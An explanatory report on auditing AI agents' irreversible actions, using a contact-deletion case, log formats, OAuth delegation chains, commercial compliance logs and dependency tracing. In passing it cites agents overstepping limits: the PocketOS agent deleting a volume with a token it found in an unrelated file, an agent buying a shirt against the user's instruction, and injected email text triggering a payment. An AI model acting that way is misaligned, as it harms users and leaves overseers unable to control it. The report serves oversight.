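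If a log does not record approval, more entries do not help unless they add that field. The agent may have produced 10,000 further entries for searches, comparisons and page views, each with a tool, a number and a time, but a reviewer still could not tell from them whether the action was approved. The gap affects every rule that depends on approval. If four of a company's ten rules depend on it, the log can be used to check only the other six, for every task the agent has run.

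The researchers say this is not a deep result, and it nearly follows from the definitions. It is useful mainly as a design test. Before deployment, without needing an incident or any data, an operator can write down its rules, list the fields each rule needs, and check that the log format contains them.

The approval field does not have to be in the deletion's own entry. A separate approval entry is enough if a trace identifier connects the two. The set F should also contain only what the case at hand requires. If the agent had deleted 12 contacts, the rule would not apply, and an auditor could see that without an approval field. Under a strict reading of the proposition, even this case would be undecidable.

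A log can contain every field and still mislead, because an entry may be false or, like Maria's approval, be based on an incomplete question. Some rules also depend on judgment rather than structure. To follow "Delete only genuine duplicates", someone must judge whether two contacts are the same customer, and the proposition does not make that easier.

An investigator can sometimes fill the gap afterwards with evidence from outside the log. Maria may remember clicking "yes", or a notification may survive in her inbox. But Nian and colleagues point out that later analysis cannot recreate a field that was never in any entry and left no trace elsewhere.

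The same reasoning gives affected third parties a place in the framework, even though it has no dimension for them. Suppose the company adopts a second rule that the agent must notify the colleague who entered a contact before deleting it. The owner of each contact is now a required field, because without it nobody could use the log to check whether the agent followed the rule for any of the 412 contacts. An operator that wants to use its log to protect people like Maria's colleagues can start by writing rules that mention them.

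### A draft for a common format

If each company designs its own fields, an outsider has to learn a new format for every investigation. Several people have proposed common formats, and *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is one of the more detailed. The August version is an internet draft, a working document circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. An individual's draft is not a standard, and this one expires in February 2027. According to its cover note, it should be cited only as work in progress.

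Every record in the draft has 12 mandatory fields. They cover the record's identifier and time, the agent and its version, the session, the type and details of the action, the outcome, how strongly the system has verified the agent's identity, whether the record was written before or after the action, and two links to the previous record. Another 15 fields are optional, including the model, a risk score and an object for recording human intervention.

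The draft covers the agent's side of Maria's record well but leaves out most of the rest. It has no fields for the user, the reversibility class, the saved prior state, the write set or the owners of the records, and nothing else in it identifies affected third parties. It also has no obvious place to record approval. The closest fits are a record that the agent referred a decision to a person and the optional field for human intervention, which the draft describes mainly in terms of overriding the agent.

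The record stores the arguments only as a hash, a fixed-length code calculated from the data. Anyone who already has the list of 412 identifiers can check it against the hash, but nobody can recover the list from the hash. The draft uses a hash for privacy, and bans raw inputs and outputs from the record. An operator that wants to keep them must store them in a separate system and link them to the record by its identifier. The investigation then depends on that second system, for which the draft sets few requirements.

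In Sharif's worked example, an agent transfers 500 pounds, and the trail contains six records, from the start of the session to its close. An outsider can see that a sanctions check came back clear, which payment policy applied and how long the transfer took. The amount is visible only because the agent also entered it as a cost estimate. The trail does not show who asked for the payment or who received it.

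Operators can add their own fields to the details of an action, and under the draft, other software should preserve fields it does not recognise. Maria's company could add a write set this way, although another company's tools would not be able to interpret it. The draft's recommended maximum for an action record is 64 kilobytes, and validators must reject any over 256. An identifier in a common format takes about 39 characters with its punctuation, so 412 of them take about 16 kilobytes, but a deletion of 10,000 records would take about 390. A large write set therefore needs its own file, with a pointer from the log.

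Maria's record would also benefit from the draft's mandatory field stating whether the system wrote the record before, during or after the action. A log written only after a deletion can document it but cannot prove that any check came first. For systems that the EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk, the draft requires two linked records for each action that changes outside state, one for the decision to allow it and one for the result. In Maria's case, these would be timestamped 10:42:07 and 10:42:09.

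Its list of outcomes is less convincing. The outcomes are success, failure, timeout, denial and referral to a person, with no value for partial success or for "unknown", which Trofimov and Novikov consider necessary. If the connection dropped after 300 deletions, the record would probably show "timeout" or "failure", and a reader could easily conclude that nothing had been deleted.

### What commercial logs record

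Many companies will use the log that comes with the agent rather than design their own. Purview, Microsoft's compliance service, collects records of Microsoft's Copilot assistants and of agents that customers build in Copilot Studio. In 2026, Anthropic extended its Compliance API to sessions in Claude Code and in Cowork, an agent for general office work (*Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*). OpenAI added logs for its coding agent, Codex, to its own compliance platform in December 2025.

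The table compares the fields listed in these products' documentation. The details for Codex come from Elastic, whose log-search software imports OpenAI's records, so OpenAI may supply fields that Elastic doesn't list.

| Field in Maria's record | Microsoft Purview | Anthropic session transcripts | OpenAI Codex log |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent and model | Agent version and model version | Product and model | Client and model |
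| Instruction | Message identifier | Full text | Full text |
| Tool arguments | Not listed | Yes, shortened by default | Yes |
| Approval | Not listed | In a separate telemetry export | Yes |
| Reversibility class | Not listed | No | Not listed |
| Saved prior state | Not listed | No | Not listed |
| Write set | Resources, each with the type of access | Only if the arguments or result contain it | Only if the arguments or result contain it |
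| Owners of the records | Not listed | No | Not listed |
| Outcome | Success or failure for each resource | Tool result and error flag | Status |

All three products identify Maria, but they differ more in how much of her request they keep. A Purview record contains identifiers for the prompt and the reply but not their text. For Copilot Studio agents, Microsoft stores the conversation separately, and a second Purview tool tries to retrieve it. A customer can set the retention period for that text to zero days, in which case the identifiers point to nothing.

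Anthropic's transcripts contain the full conversation, including tool calls and their results. However, according to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, the service cuts each tool input after 10,000 bytes unless the person retrieving it asks for more. At 39 bytes per identifier, the default view would show about 255 of Maria's 412 contacts and leave out the other 157 or so, possibly including many of her colleagues' contacts. The transcript marks the input as shortened, and an investigator can request up to about one megabyte, which is enough to recover the full list. But someone who exports transcripts with the default settings and deletes the originals would lose the missing identifiers.

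Times in these transcripts are also approximate. Anthropic reconstructs a session on a user's computer from the requests that reached its servers, and all messages from one request have the same timestamp. The order of the messages is reliable, but the transcript cannot show that a deletion finished at exactly 10:42:09.

The products differ most in how they record approval. The Codex log records decisions on suggested tool calls, such as "approved" or "denied". Anthropic's transcripts have no such field, but Cowork can export separate telemetry that includes an event for each permission decision. The customer has to set up this export, and current versions leave out the tool's arguments unless the customer turns them on. An investigator at Maria's company might find the deletion in the transcript and the approval in the telemetry, or find no record of approval because nobody had set up the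 export. In the second case, the company's 50-contact rule would be undecidable by the reasoning of Proposition 1.

None of the documented formats has a dedicated field for the write set. Microsoft Purview comes closest. Its records list each file, email or other resource that Copilot accessed, whether Copilot read, created or modified it, and whether the action succeeded. This is useful when an agent edits a document, but for a shared database the record might show only that the agent modified the database, whether it deleted one contact or all of them.

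Anthropic's documentation says that transcripts from users' machines show what someone asked Claude to do and what it returned, "not what occurred on the device". If the deletion tool replies "412 contacts deleted", that message is the transcript's only record of the deletion. A support page nevertheless describes the combined coverage of chats, Cowork and Claude Code as "one audit trail" in which each session is attributable to a user. This trail records requests well, but it includes effects only where the tools report them.

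Vendors record detailed changes in one area, the configuration of the agents themselves. Copilot Studio has 21 types of event for building and managing an agent, including one for changing its icon, and a single type for everything that happens when people use it. OpenAI's Codex log holds the previous and new values when an administrator changes the default model or network access. Elastic's list has no equivalent for data that the agent changes through a tool. Vendors can evidently log before-and-after values, but they built these fields for administrators who want to control the agent, and the people whose data it affects have had no comparable say.

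The products also leave out some groups of sessions. Anthropic's transcripts cover only its own applications, so they would not have helped PocketOS, whose agent ran in Cursor. They also exclude Claude Code when a customer runs it with a developer's API key or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Copilot Studio excludes some channels, and OpenAI's platform is open only to business and education customers on certain plans. OpenAI keeps the logs for 30 days and advises customers who need them longer to download them continuously. If one of Maria's colleagues first noticed in December that a contact was missing, the company would need to have made its own copy of the logs.

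Even within a covered session, Anthropic marks some messages as "not captured". Its documentation warns that a record of these messages may still exist, because the label also covers content that the company withholds under its own policies.

An operator can close part of the gap without waiting for vendors. Anthropic's transcripts and OpenAI's logs both keep the results that tools return, so Maria's company could change its deletion tool to return the identifier and owner of every contact it deletes, instead of just a total. The existing log would then include the write set and the owners, subject to the usual size limits on results. This works only for tools the company controls, and the list is only as accurate as the tool that produces it. The saved copy and the reversibility class would still need a separate system, because both must exist before the tool runs.

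## Linking an action to the person and authority behind it

Even a complete write set doesn't show who was behind a change. The entry "Maria, account 118" in the example record is only as reliable as the credential the agent presented to the customer database. If the agent used Maria's own login, the database records its changes as hers. If it used a key shared by all the company's agents, the database has no record of which agent or person was responsible.

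*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes between impersonation and delegation. When an agent impersonates a user, any service that receives its requests cannot tell the two apart. An agent with delegated authority keeps its own identity, and its requests show that it represents the user.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a service accepting a plain API key checks only that the sender has it, so it can't distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one. They also warn of "shadow agents", which staff set up without registering them, often with a borrowed key. In their review of 89 sources, they found few documented deployments that reliably let someone trace every important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and contest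 it afterwards.

### Building the link

If Maria's company wants its database to distinguish her from the agent, it first gives the agent its own identity. Surapani and colleagues recommend an identity record that covers the running copy of the agent, its operator, the person who authorised it, its tools, its permissions and how long those permissions last.

The agent then needs a token that identifies both Maria and itself. OAuth is a common standard for giving a program limited access to a service without handing over the user's password. In an OAuth token exchange, the agent sends an authorisation server one token that represents Maria and another that represents the agent. The server checks both and can return a new token, which might contain:

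```
{
  "sub": "maria-118",
  "act": { "sub": "contacts-agent" },
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "scope": "contacts.read contacts.delete"
}
```

The outer "sub" is the subject, Maria, and "act" contains the actor, the agent. The other two lines limit the token to one service and two kinds of operation. However, the standard makes the agent's own token optional and lets the server decide whether to include both identities, so a company can use token exchange and still end up with impersonation. The "act" entry also doesn't have to indicate whether the actor is an AI agent or an ordinary program. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to classify actors.

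If the agent hands part of the work to another agent, it should pass on only the permissions that part requires. An agent that only compares email addresses needs "contacts.read" but not "contacts.delete". Surapani and colleagues describe what can happen otherwise. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without the read-only restriction, and the payment tool accepts the finance agent's valid credential.

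Even a narrow permission describes only roughly what the user wanted. A permission such as "email.send" usually doesn't specify the recipient or the task. The token that grants it may also remain valid after the task is done. Under the token exchange standard, cancelling the original token doesn't necessarily cancel tokens that the server issued in exchange for it.

To connect the records, the agent attaches the trace identifier (T-0874 in Maria's case) to every request, and each system that handles a request stores the identifier. The database also writes its own record of the identities, the operation and the time, based on the request it received rather than on what the agent reports. If the agent's log lists 340 deletions and the database's lists 412, an investigator will know that something is wrong.

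The link fails if any step uses a credential that doesn't carry these identities. In May 2026, two engineers proposed standards work on agent auditing, and another engineer, Sweeney, asked for guidance on delegation chains in which some steps use cookies, API keys or custom session tokens. PocketOS's agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file, so an investigator tracing the action back from Railway would have had to stop at that token.

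### Four kinds of record

Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of the research institute Fraunhofer SIT made the proposal in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), which divides the evidence into four types of record. The right-hand column applies them to Maria's task, with an invented helper agent.

| Record | What it captures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, instructions, approvals and refusals | Maria's request and her answer to "Delete 412 duplicate contacts?" |
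| Action | An operation, at the point where it took effect | The deletion of the contacts |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, with what permissions and limits | The contacts agent gives a helper agent read access for ten minutes |
| Authorisation transition | A change in permissions, with the state before and after, the cause and who made it | Maria's approval adds permission to delete |

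All four records share a trace identifier. Each record also contains the identifier of the event that led to it, so an auditor can work back from the deletion to the instruction. The fields listed in the previous section would be spread over several of these records.

An agent's permissions can change during a task, so these changes have their own record type. An auditor can replay the records in sequence to work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

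The draft's sample records show, probably by accident, why this is useful. In the samples, which share one trace identifier, an agent creates a calendar event at 10:00, and the action record lists permission to write to the calendar. But according to the authorisation transition record, the user granted that permission at 10:02, and before then the agent could only read the calendar. At 10:01, the agent also gives another agent permission to send email, although none of the samples shows that it had this permission itself. These problems do no harm in samples that are only meant to illustrate the format. In a real log, however, the action record alone would have looked fine, and a reader would have found the two problems only by checking the other records.

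Kühlewind and Birkholz want the recorder to be separate from the agent because the auditor is investigating the agent, and an outsider has no reason to accept the agent's own log as proof. In their draft, an independent auditing service signs the records, and the auditor compares them with records from the services the agent used. A company may run the agent and the recorder in the same process, but then the two could produce a false record together. The draft's remedy is to register the records with an outside transparency log (covered later).

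The architecture has limits that its designers acknowledge. It doesn't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if everyone involved colludes.

The first version, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, appeared in May 2026. The current version, from 7 September, keeps the four record types and adds chains of agents. It drops "AI" from the title because the design also suits other software that acts with delegated authority. It also adds an option for each agent to run its own record store and send its records to the store of the agent it is dealing with. According to the draft, this requires more trust in the agents' operators, but it leaves the other party with a copy, which makes it harder for one side to change its account later.

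The draft has no formal standing at the IETF and expires in March 2027. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) requested a meeting to form a working group. According to the proposal, existing standards such as OAuth could carry most of the information with some extensions, and the main gap was a shared data model for the records. The request's status page lists it as declined on 6 July. Companies can adopt the design on their own, but they have no agreed format for exchanging the records.

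### A real record from Microsoft's logs

Some of this already exists inside single companies' systems. Microsoft Entra, which manages identities and logins, can give an agent its own identity. In Graeber, in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, the security researcher Matt Graeber staged an incident on 8 May 2026 in which an agent sent a suspicious email on his behalf. These are some of the fields from the resulting email log, with long values shortened:

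| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| CreationTime | 2026-05-08T15:27:05 | When the log recorded the email |
| Operation | Send | What happened |
| Subject | Here is your invoice | The email's subject line |
| UserId | matt@ContosoCorp… | The user |
| AgentId | 8cd0a10f… | The agent |
| AgentBlueprintId | beddadf7… | The template for this agent |
| ClientIP | 40.126.23.26 | Where the request seemed to come from |
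| UniqueTokenId | G3_-L_hu… | The token that the agent used |
| ClientRequestId | eea70650… | The individual request |

This record identifies both the user and the agent, but the network address belongs to Microsoft, so it doesn't show where the request came from. Graeber used the token and request identifiers to find the same request in the log of Microsoft Graph, the API that sent the email. That log contained the true address, 51.3.97.221.

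The token identifier also led to a third log, the sign-in log, which contained the agent's name (Agent001) and permissions. A fourth record showed that the user had consented to the agent's access about 21 minutes before the email.

None of these logs explicitly states that the agent signed in on a user's behalf. An investigator has to infer it from two fields in the sign-in log:

| How the agent signed in | Sign-in log | agentType | agentSubjectType |
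|---|---|---|---|
| On its own authority | Service principals (identities for software) | agenticAppInstance | Not needed |
| Through a user account created for the agent | Non-interactive users | agenticAppInstance | agentIDuser |
| On behalf of a human user | Non-interactive users | agenticAppInstance | notAgentic |

In the last row, "notAgentic" describes the person the agent represents, not the agent. Someone searching for that value to find human activity could easily misread the entry.

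Entra's audit log, which covers administrative changes, also has an agentType field, where any value other than "notAgentic" indicates that an agent was involved. According to Microsoft, this log records an agent's activity under the existing type of identity it used, so changes to an agent's user account appear as user events. A program that retrieves the logs through Microsoft Graph must send a special header to receive two of the agentType values, including the one for an agent's user account. An investigator who doesn't know this may miss some agents.

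The logs from the staged incident show whose authority the agent used, but not what the user asked for. The agent had permission to send any email, so the permission doesn't show that the user requested this one. The requests also came from PowerShell, a command-line tool, so Graeber may have sent the email by script under the agent's identity. The logs would look much the same if a language model had chosen to send it. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need the user's instruction and the agent's record of the task.

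### The shirt dispute

Joining these logs was possible because Microsoft ran all the systems, but a purchase usually involves several companies. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes a hypothetical dispute in which a user asks an agent to look for a shirt under $30 without buying it. The agent orders one anyway, and the user challenges the charge.

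| Company | What its records establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | An order came through the user's account | Whether the user had allowed a purchase |
| Agent provider | The user said not to buy | Whether this task led to the charge |
| Payment service | The user was charged | What the user had asked the agent to do |

All three sets of records may be accurate. The user may have given the agent access to the shop weeks earlier, with permission to check out. When the agent presents its token, the retailer sees valid access and completes the sale. The agent provider does not send the retailer the instruction not to buy.

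Luitel proposes that the provider turn the user's instruction into limits that other companies' systems can check. For an instruction to look for a shirt, the limits might be that the agent can search for 15 minutes, can't buy anything and can't give another agent the power to buy. The user approves the limits before the agent starts, and the provider signs a record linking them to the user's account, the agent and a task reference. The task reference is sent with every request, like a trace identifier, but it doesn't give the agent any authority, so the retailer has to check the signed limits before accepting an order.

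These records make the dispute easier to investigate. If the signed limits prohibited buying and the retailer accepted the order anyway, the failure was at checkout. If the limits allowed buying, the provider had translated the instruction wrongly and the user had approved the mistake. If the order had no task reference, it went through a route that bypassed the check. If the user changed their mind partway and told the agent to buy the shirt, an authorisation transition record would show the change. Who should bear the cost is a separate legal question.

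Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) partly links an action to the person and authority behind it by recording the limits the user approved and the information each participant received. But it doesn't specify how long companies must keep those records or how anyone can retrieve them later. The NIST project on agent identity won't fill this gap soon, because Luitel notes that its initial phase covers agents inside organisations and excludes those from untrusted outside sources.

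### Chains of several agents

Linking an action to the person and authority behind it gets harder when agents delegate to other agents. In an example from Kühlewind and Birkholz, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To claim a refund, the user needs to know which of the three agents went wrong.

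Ordinary logs tend to record only the last step in a chain of delegation. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues describe a log that shows agent B calling an outside service but not that agent A gave it the task. Their own Aegis tool has the same weakness, since it records the session and the agent that made the call but not the full chain that led to it.

OAuth tokens can carry a longer chain, with one "act" entry inside another. If the contacts agent brings in a helper, the helper's token could contain:

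```
"sub": "maria-118",
"act": {
  "sub": "helper-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "contacts-agent" }
}
```

In OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a token can carry a nested list of actors, with the current actor outermost. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier actors are informational only. The standard also doesn't define how servers should extend, preserve or check the chain. If a request passes from A to B to C to D, every exchange may be valid and D may still be unable to tell how the request reached it.

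In a June revision, Prasad and colleagues propose giving each workflow a fixed identifier. In the stronger versions of their scheme, every agent that passes the request on also signs a proof of its step, and the token carries a running commitment to the steps so far. An auditor can then check that a particular agent took part without having to trust the authorisation server.

The scheme lets companies hide part of the chain, because a bank, for example, may not want every supplier to see its internal systems. But a service that sees only the current agent can't base its decision on who handled the request earlier. The chain also leaves out an agent that receives a request but doesn't pass it on, although that agent can sign an optional acknowledgement. If an agent splits a task between several others, each branch has its own chain, and the auditor has to combine them.

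Even a perfect chain wouldn't settle the flight dispute, because it proves who took part but not what they told each other. Surapani and colleagues warn that each handover may shorten, change or lose part of the original request. The auditor therefore needs the messages between the agents, which count as interaction records in Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture. The user's agent made the mistake if it asked the agency for "a flight" and left out "cheap". The agency was at fault if its agent received "the cheapest fare" but asked the airline for business class.

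### Inferring which agent wrote a text

Sometimes the logs are gone and only a text remains, such as a report pasted into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents implicit execution tracing, a way to recover which agent wrote which part of the text.

Every agent has a secret key that slightly changes the probabilities with which its language model chooses the next token. A token in this sense is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one, not a credential. Readers can't see the pattern, but an auditor who has a registry of the keys can test for it. For each agent a, the auditor calculates

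f(t, a) = (1/w) × [xₜ(a) + xₜ₊₁(a) + … + xₜ₊w₋₁(a)],

where xⱼ(a) measures how well the token at position j fits agent a's key, and w is the number of tokens in the window, normally 64. The agent with the highest score is the likely author of that stretch. The auditor slides the window through the text, looks for points where the lead changes, and assigns each section between them to an agent.

In tests with groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Two general-purpose language models that had only the text to go on got less than a third right. Existing watermarking methods, which also hide a pattern in the text, did much better than the language models once the researchers gave each agent its own key. The new method beat the best of them by only 2.4 to 6.5 percentage points, so most of the benefit seems to come from marking the text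 at all.

Knowing who wrote a passage doesn't establish who caused a failure. The researchers also asked a small language model to identify which agent caused the failures in recorded tasks. With the agents' names in the transcript, it was right in 35% to 54% of cases, depending on how it searched. Without the names, its accuracy fell to between 0% and 4%, and implicit tracing raised it to between 21% and 24%. A stronger model might do better, but this accuracy is far too low for assigning blame.

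Editing also weakens the signal. Translating the text into French and back had little effect, but doing the same through Chinese lowered accuracy by more than five percentage points, as did replacing a tenth of the sections with unmarked text. The researchers gave the method the correct boundaries between sections in these tests, so real cases would probably be harder. They did not test deliberate attempts to remove or forge the signal.

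Implicit tracing works only if the operators have built the keys into their agents beforehand and the auditor has the registry. It also needs a reasonable amount of text. A window of 64 tokens is roughly 50 words, so a one-line message may be too short to attribute reliably. The main limitation for irreversible actions is that many leave no text. Implicit tracing might help identify which agent drafted a harmful email, but it can't identify which agent deleted a database. It doesn't identify the person who gave the instruction in either case.

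## Finding out whose data was affected

To find the people an action harmed, an investigator has to trace from the action to the data it changed, and then to whatever used that data afterwards. The delegation chain leads the other way, back to the person who authorised the action. Surapani and colleagues use one graph to show who passed authority to whom and another to show where information came from and where it can flow. Investigators need the information graph to find affected third parties.

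### Four groups of people

Suppose Maria's company runs a nightly program that compares the customer database with the appointment calendar. At 02:00 on 15 October, about fifteen hours after the agent deleted the 412 contacts, the program finds 19 future appointments whose contacts no longer exist. It cancels the appointments and emails the customers. At 07:00, another program counts the contacts for a sales report, which three managers open.

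By then the deletion has affected four groups of people, and an investigator has to look in a different place for each.

| Group | Where to find them | In Maria's case |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of the changed records | The owners field of the log entry | Maria and six colleagues |
| People the records describe (subjects) | The customer number in each record | 396 customers, some with several duplicates |
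| People who relied on the records | Logs of later reads, and the owners of whatever changed as a result | Two engineers who lost appointments; three managers with a wrong figure |
| People who received data | Logs of outgoing messages, exports and page views | Anyone who reads the three shared office mailboxes that received cancellation emails |

The groups overlap, but their members need different things. A colleague may want a lost contact restored. A customer whose engineer is no longer coming needs a new appointment, preferably arranged before they stay home to wait. The managers need a corrected figure.

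Data subjects are harder to list than data owners. The notes in a customer's contact record may mention the customer's assistant or spouse, who can't be found by customer number. A list of subjects built from identifiers may therefore leave people out.

### Searching outward from the write set

The procedure is simple if the records exist:

1. Take the write set from the action's log entry.
2. Look up the owner and subject of every record in it.
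3. Find every process that read one of those records, or looked for one, after the change.
4. Take the write sets of those processes and repeat from step 2 until no new records turn up.
5. Along the way, list everyone who viewed a changed record and every outside address that received one.

This is a search over a dependency graph, which has two kinds of node, records and processes. An arrow runs from each process to the records it changed, and from each changed record to the processes that later used it. Let W(a) be the write set of action a, and let R(a) contain W(a) and every record that the arrows lead to from there. Then

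affected(a) = the owners and subjects of all records in R(a).

For Maria's deletion, the search goes like this:

| Round | Process | Records changed | People added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Deletion, 14 October, 10:42 | 412 contacts | 7 owners, 396 customers |
| 1 | Nightly sync, 02:00 | 19 appointments | 2 engineers |
| 1 | Sales report, 07:00 | 1 total | None, because the report belongs to a department |
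| 2 | No further process | None | None |

R(a) contains 432 records. Of the 19 appointments, 14 belonged to Maria or the six colleagues, and the other five belonged to two engineers who had never entered any of the deleted contacts. The write set alone would not have identified these engineers or shown that 19 of the 396 customers had a more urgent problem than the rest.

The formula covers owners and subjects, but it misses the three managers, who own nothing that changed. They appear only in the log of who opened the report, so finding them also requires step 5.

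Times matter too. The previous night's sync also used these contacts, but it ran before the deletion and so doesn't belong in the result.

Deletions add a complication, because they can affect a later process that never reads the deleted records. The 412 contacts were already gone when the sync ran on 15 October, and it cancelled the appointments because it looked for contacts and didn't find them. If the log lists only the records that each process received, the sync will seem unrelated to the deletion, so the log also has to include what each process searched for.

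### Why the mapping has to come before the deletion

Many databases store the name of the person who entered a record in the record itself, so deleting a contact also deletes the link to the colleague who entered it, except in any saved copy. A larger deletion may also remove the table of staff or customers that shows whom the identifiers refer to.

The safe order is to select the matching records, write their identifiers, owners and subjects to a log outside the database, and then delete exactly those identifiers. If the tool deletes by running the original condition again, it may also delete a contact that was added in the meantime and isn't in the log. Some databases can return the deleted rows as part of the delete command, so the tool can log the rows that the command actually deleted. The operator still has to account separately for rows that the database removes automatically, such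 as the notes attached to a contact.

None of this would have helped PocketOS, whose agent deleted a storage volume rather than a list of records. For actions of that size, the operator needs a regularly updated list, stored elsewhere, of whose data each volume or database holds.

The text of a query doesn't identify the records it matched, so logging the text alone isn't enough to find out whose data was affected. In a test of a recovery system called Warp, an attacker injected a one-line database command that added the word "attack" to every page of a wiki. To work out later which rows that command changed, an investigator would need the whole database as it was when the command ran. Warp therefore records the identifiers of all the rows that each write query affects.

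### Searching an index instead of raw logs

If the company has 2 terabytes of raw logs and can read them at 1 gigabyte a second, one pass takes about 33 minutes. An investigator using text searches needs several passes, because they have to find the sync before they know which appointments to look for. A program that reads the log in time order could follow the whole chain in a single pass, but every new question would take another 33 minutes.

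Two indexes remove most of this work. The first is organized by record and lists every process that changed, read or looked for that record. The second is organized by person and lists the records each person owns or appears in. If a lookup takes 10 milliseconds, 432 lookups one after another take a little over 4 seconds. These figures are illustrative, but the time saved is large enough that the exact speeds hardly matter.

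A colleague who notices one missing contact will most likely ask whether the agent affected any of their other data, and may not know which action to ask about. The index by person also makes it possible to look this up without knowing the action.

The company has to build both indexes as actions happen. Building them after an incident means reading the raw logs first.

### Retro and Warp

Computer scientists at MIT built systems that trace effects this way well before AI agents existed. The first, Retro, repairs a Linux computer after a break-in. Kim, Wang and colleagues described it in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (2010).

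Retro logs every system call (a program's request to the operating system) and takes regular snapshots of the files. From these it builds an "action history graph" that links files to the processes that read or wrote them. After a break-in, an administrator identifies the attacker's first action. Retro restores the files that this action changed, re-runs the legitimate processes that depended on them, and checks whether their results differ. If so, it repeats these steps for whatever used those results.

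Checking whether a dependency made a difference greatly reduces the list of affected data. In one test of Retro, an attacker changed the administrator's password. Every login reads the password file, so every later login seems to depend on the attacker. Retro repaired 430 processes and 274 files when it followed all such links, but only 1 process and 4 files when it checked whether the part of a file that a process used had changed.

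Retro recovered from all ten attacks in the tests. Six recoveries needed no human input, two needed someone to confirm that a login was the attacker's, and two needed someone to redo some work by hand. With Retro running, a site for submitting conference papers ran 35% slower and produced 4 gigabytes of logs a day, and programs that made heavy use of the system slowed by up to 127%. Giving Retro its own processor core removed the slowdown for the conference site.

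*Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011) presents Warp, which applies the idea to websites with databases, a setting closer to Maria's case. Warp gives each row a permanent identifier, keeps every past version of the row, and logs the queries behind each page visit.

A database table usually holds many people's data, so treating the table as one object would link all of them to each other. Warp divides tables into partitions by the columns that queries commonly search, such as a wiki page's title. If an attacker changed one page, Warp skips queries that searched only for other titles. This also covers deletions, because the link depends on what a query searched for rather than what it found. If Warp can't determine which partitions a query used, it assumes the query used all of them.

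The researchers tested Warp on MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, with 5,000 simulated users:

| What went wrong | Page visits re-run | Database queries re-run | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious script in a link | 14 of 50,011 | 281 of 1,222,656 | 48 seconds |
| Malicious script stored in a page | 32 of 50,007 | 733 of 1,222,652 | 57 seconds |
| Database command that changed every page | 26 of 50,005 | 578 of 1,222,495 | 273 seconds |
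| Administrator gave a user access by mistake | 11 of 50,000 | 133 of 1,222,308 | 42 seconds |

The last row most resembles an agent's error, since nobody exploited a software flaw. An administrator granted a user the wrong permission, and the user edited pages with it. Warp found and reversed those edits in under a minute, and most of the other 50,000 page visits didn't slow it down.

Warp also handled ordinary software faults, such as one that made a website lose its users' comments. In four such tests, Warp wrongly flagged no dependencies, while an earlier recovery system wrongly flagged between 82 and 119 when nobody had told it which tables to ignore.

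In tests with 100 users, two of the security fixes affected every request, so Warp had to re-run every page visit. These repairs took 27 and 29 minutes, for activity that had originally needed about 3 minutes of processor time. Late discovery also made the search longer. When the victims' visits came at the start of the test period instead of the end, the number of queries to re-run rose from 258 to 1,800, and the repair time rose from 18 to 67 seconds.

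Warp reduced the number of pages the server could handle by 24% to 27% and stored 2 to 3.2 gigabytes a day at full load. Building the index was a separate step that took 24 to 28 milliseconds per page visit. MediaWiki needed 89 lines of annotations to specify row identifiers and partitions for its 42 tables. An operator could add owner and subject columns to these annotations with little extra work.

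An investigator needs a list of the people affected, and may not need the repaired database that both systems produce. But the systems also re-run processes to rule out dependencies that made no difference, and this is harder with agents. Warp replays the recorded time and random numbers so that an ordinary program behaves as it did before, but an agent given the same instruction again may choose different steps for reasons unrelated to the error.

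Warp also can't undo a disclosure, but Chandra and colleagues point out that it can help identify the users affected. A later MIT thesis, *Automated intrusion recovery for web applications*, added two more prototypes and demonstrated recovery in applications that span several websites.

### Provenance records for agents

A record of what a result depended on is called *provenance*. W3C PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, describes it with three main classes. An *entity* is a piece of data, an *activity* is something that used or produced data, and an *agent* is whoever or whatever was responsible. In PROV, Maria and the software are agents, the deletion and the sync are activities, and the contacts and appointments are entities.

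PROV was not designed for language models. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds classes for an AI agent, its tool calls, each use of a model, the prompt and the response. A developer marks each tool with a line of code, and the system then records the tool's inputs and outputs and links them to the model's response. Users can search the resulting graph back to the data behind a decision and forward to whatever the decision influenced.

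The example comes from a 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent chooses settings for each layer of a metal part. Each decision feeds into the next, so one error may spread through thousands of layers. If a researcher finds a bad decision at layer 2, a forward search lists the later decisions that depended on it. The evaluation demonstrates such searches on a workflow that imitates the real one, but gives no figures for speed, cost or missed links. The model also attributes data to whoever produced it, but has no separate relation for the person a record describes, so Maria's company would have to add one.

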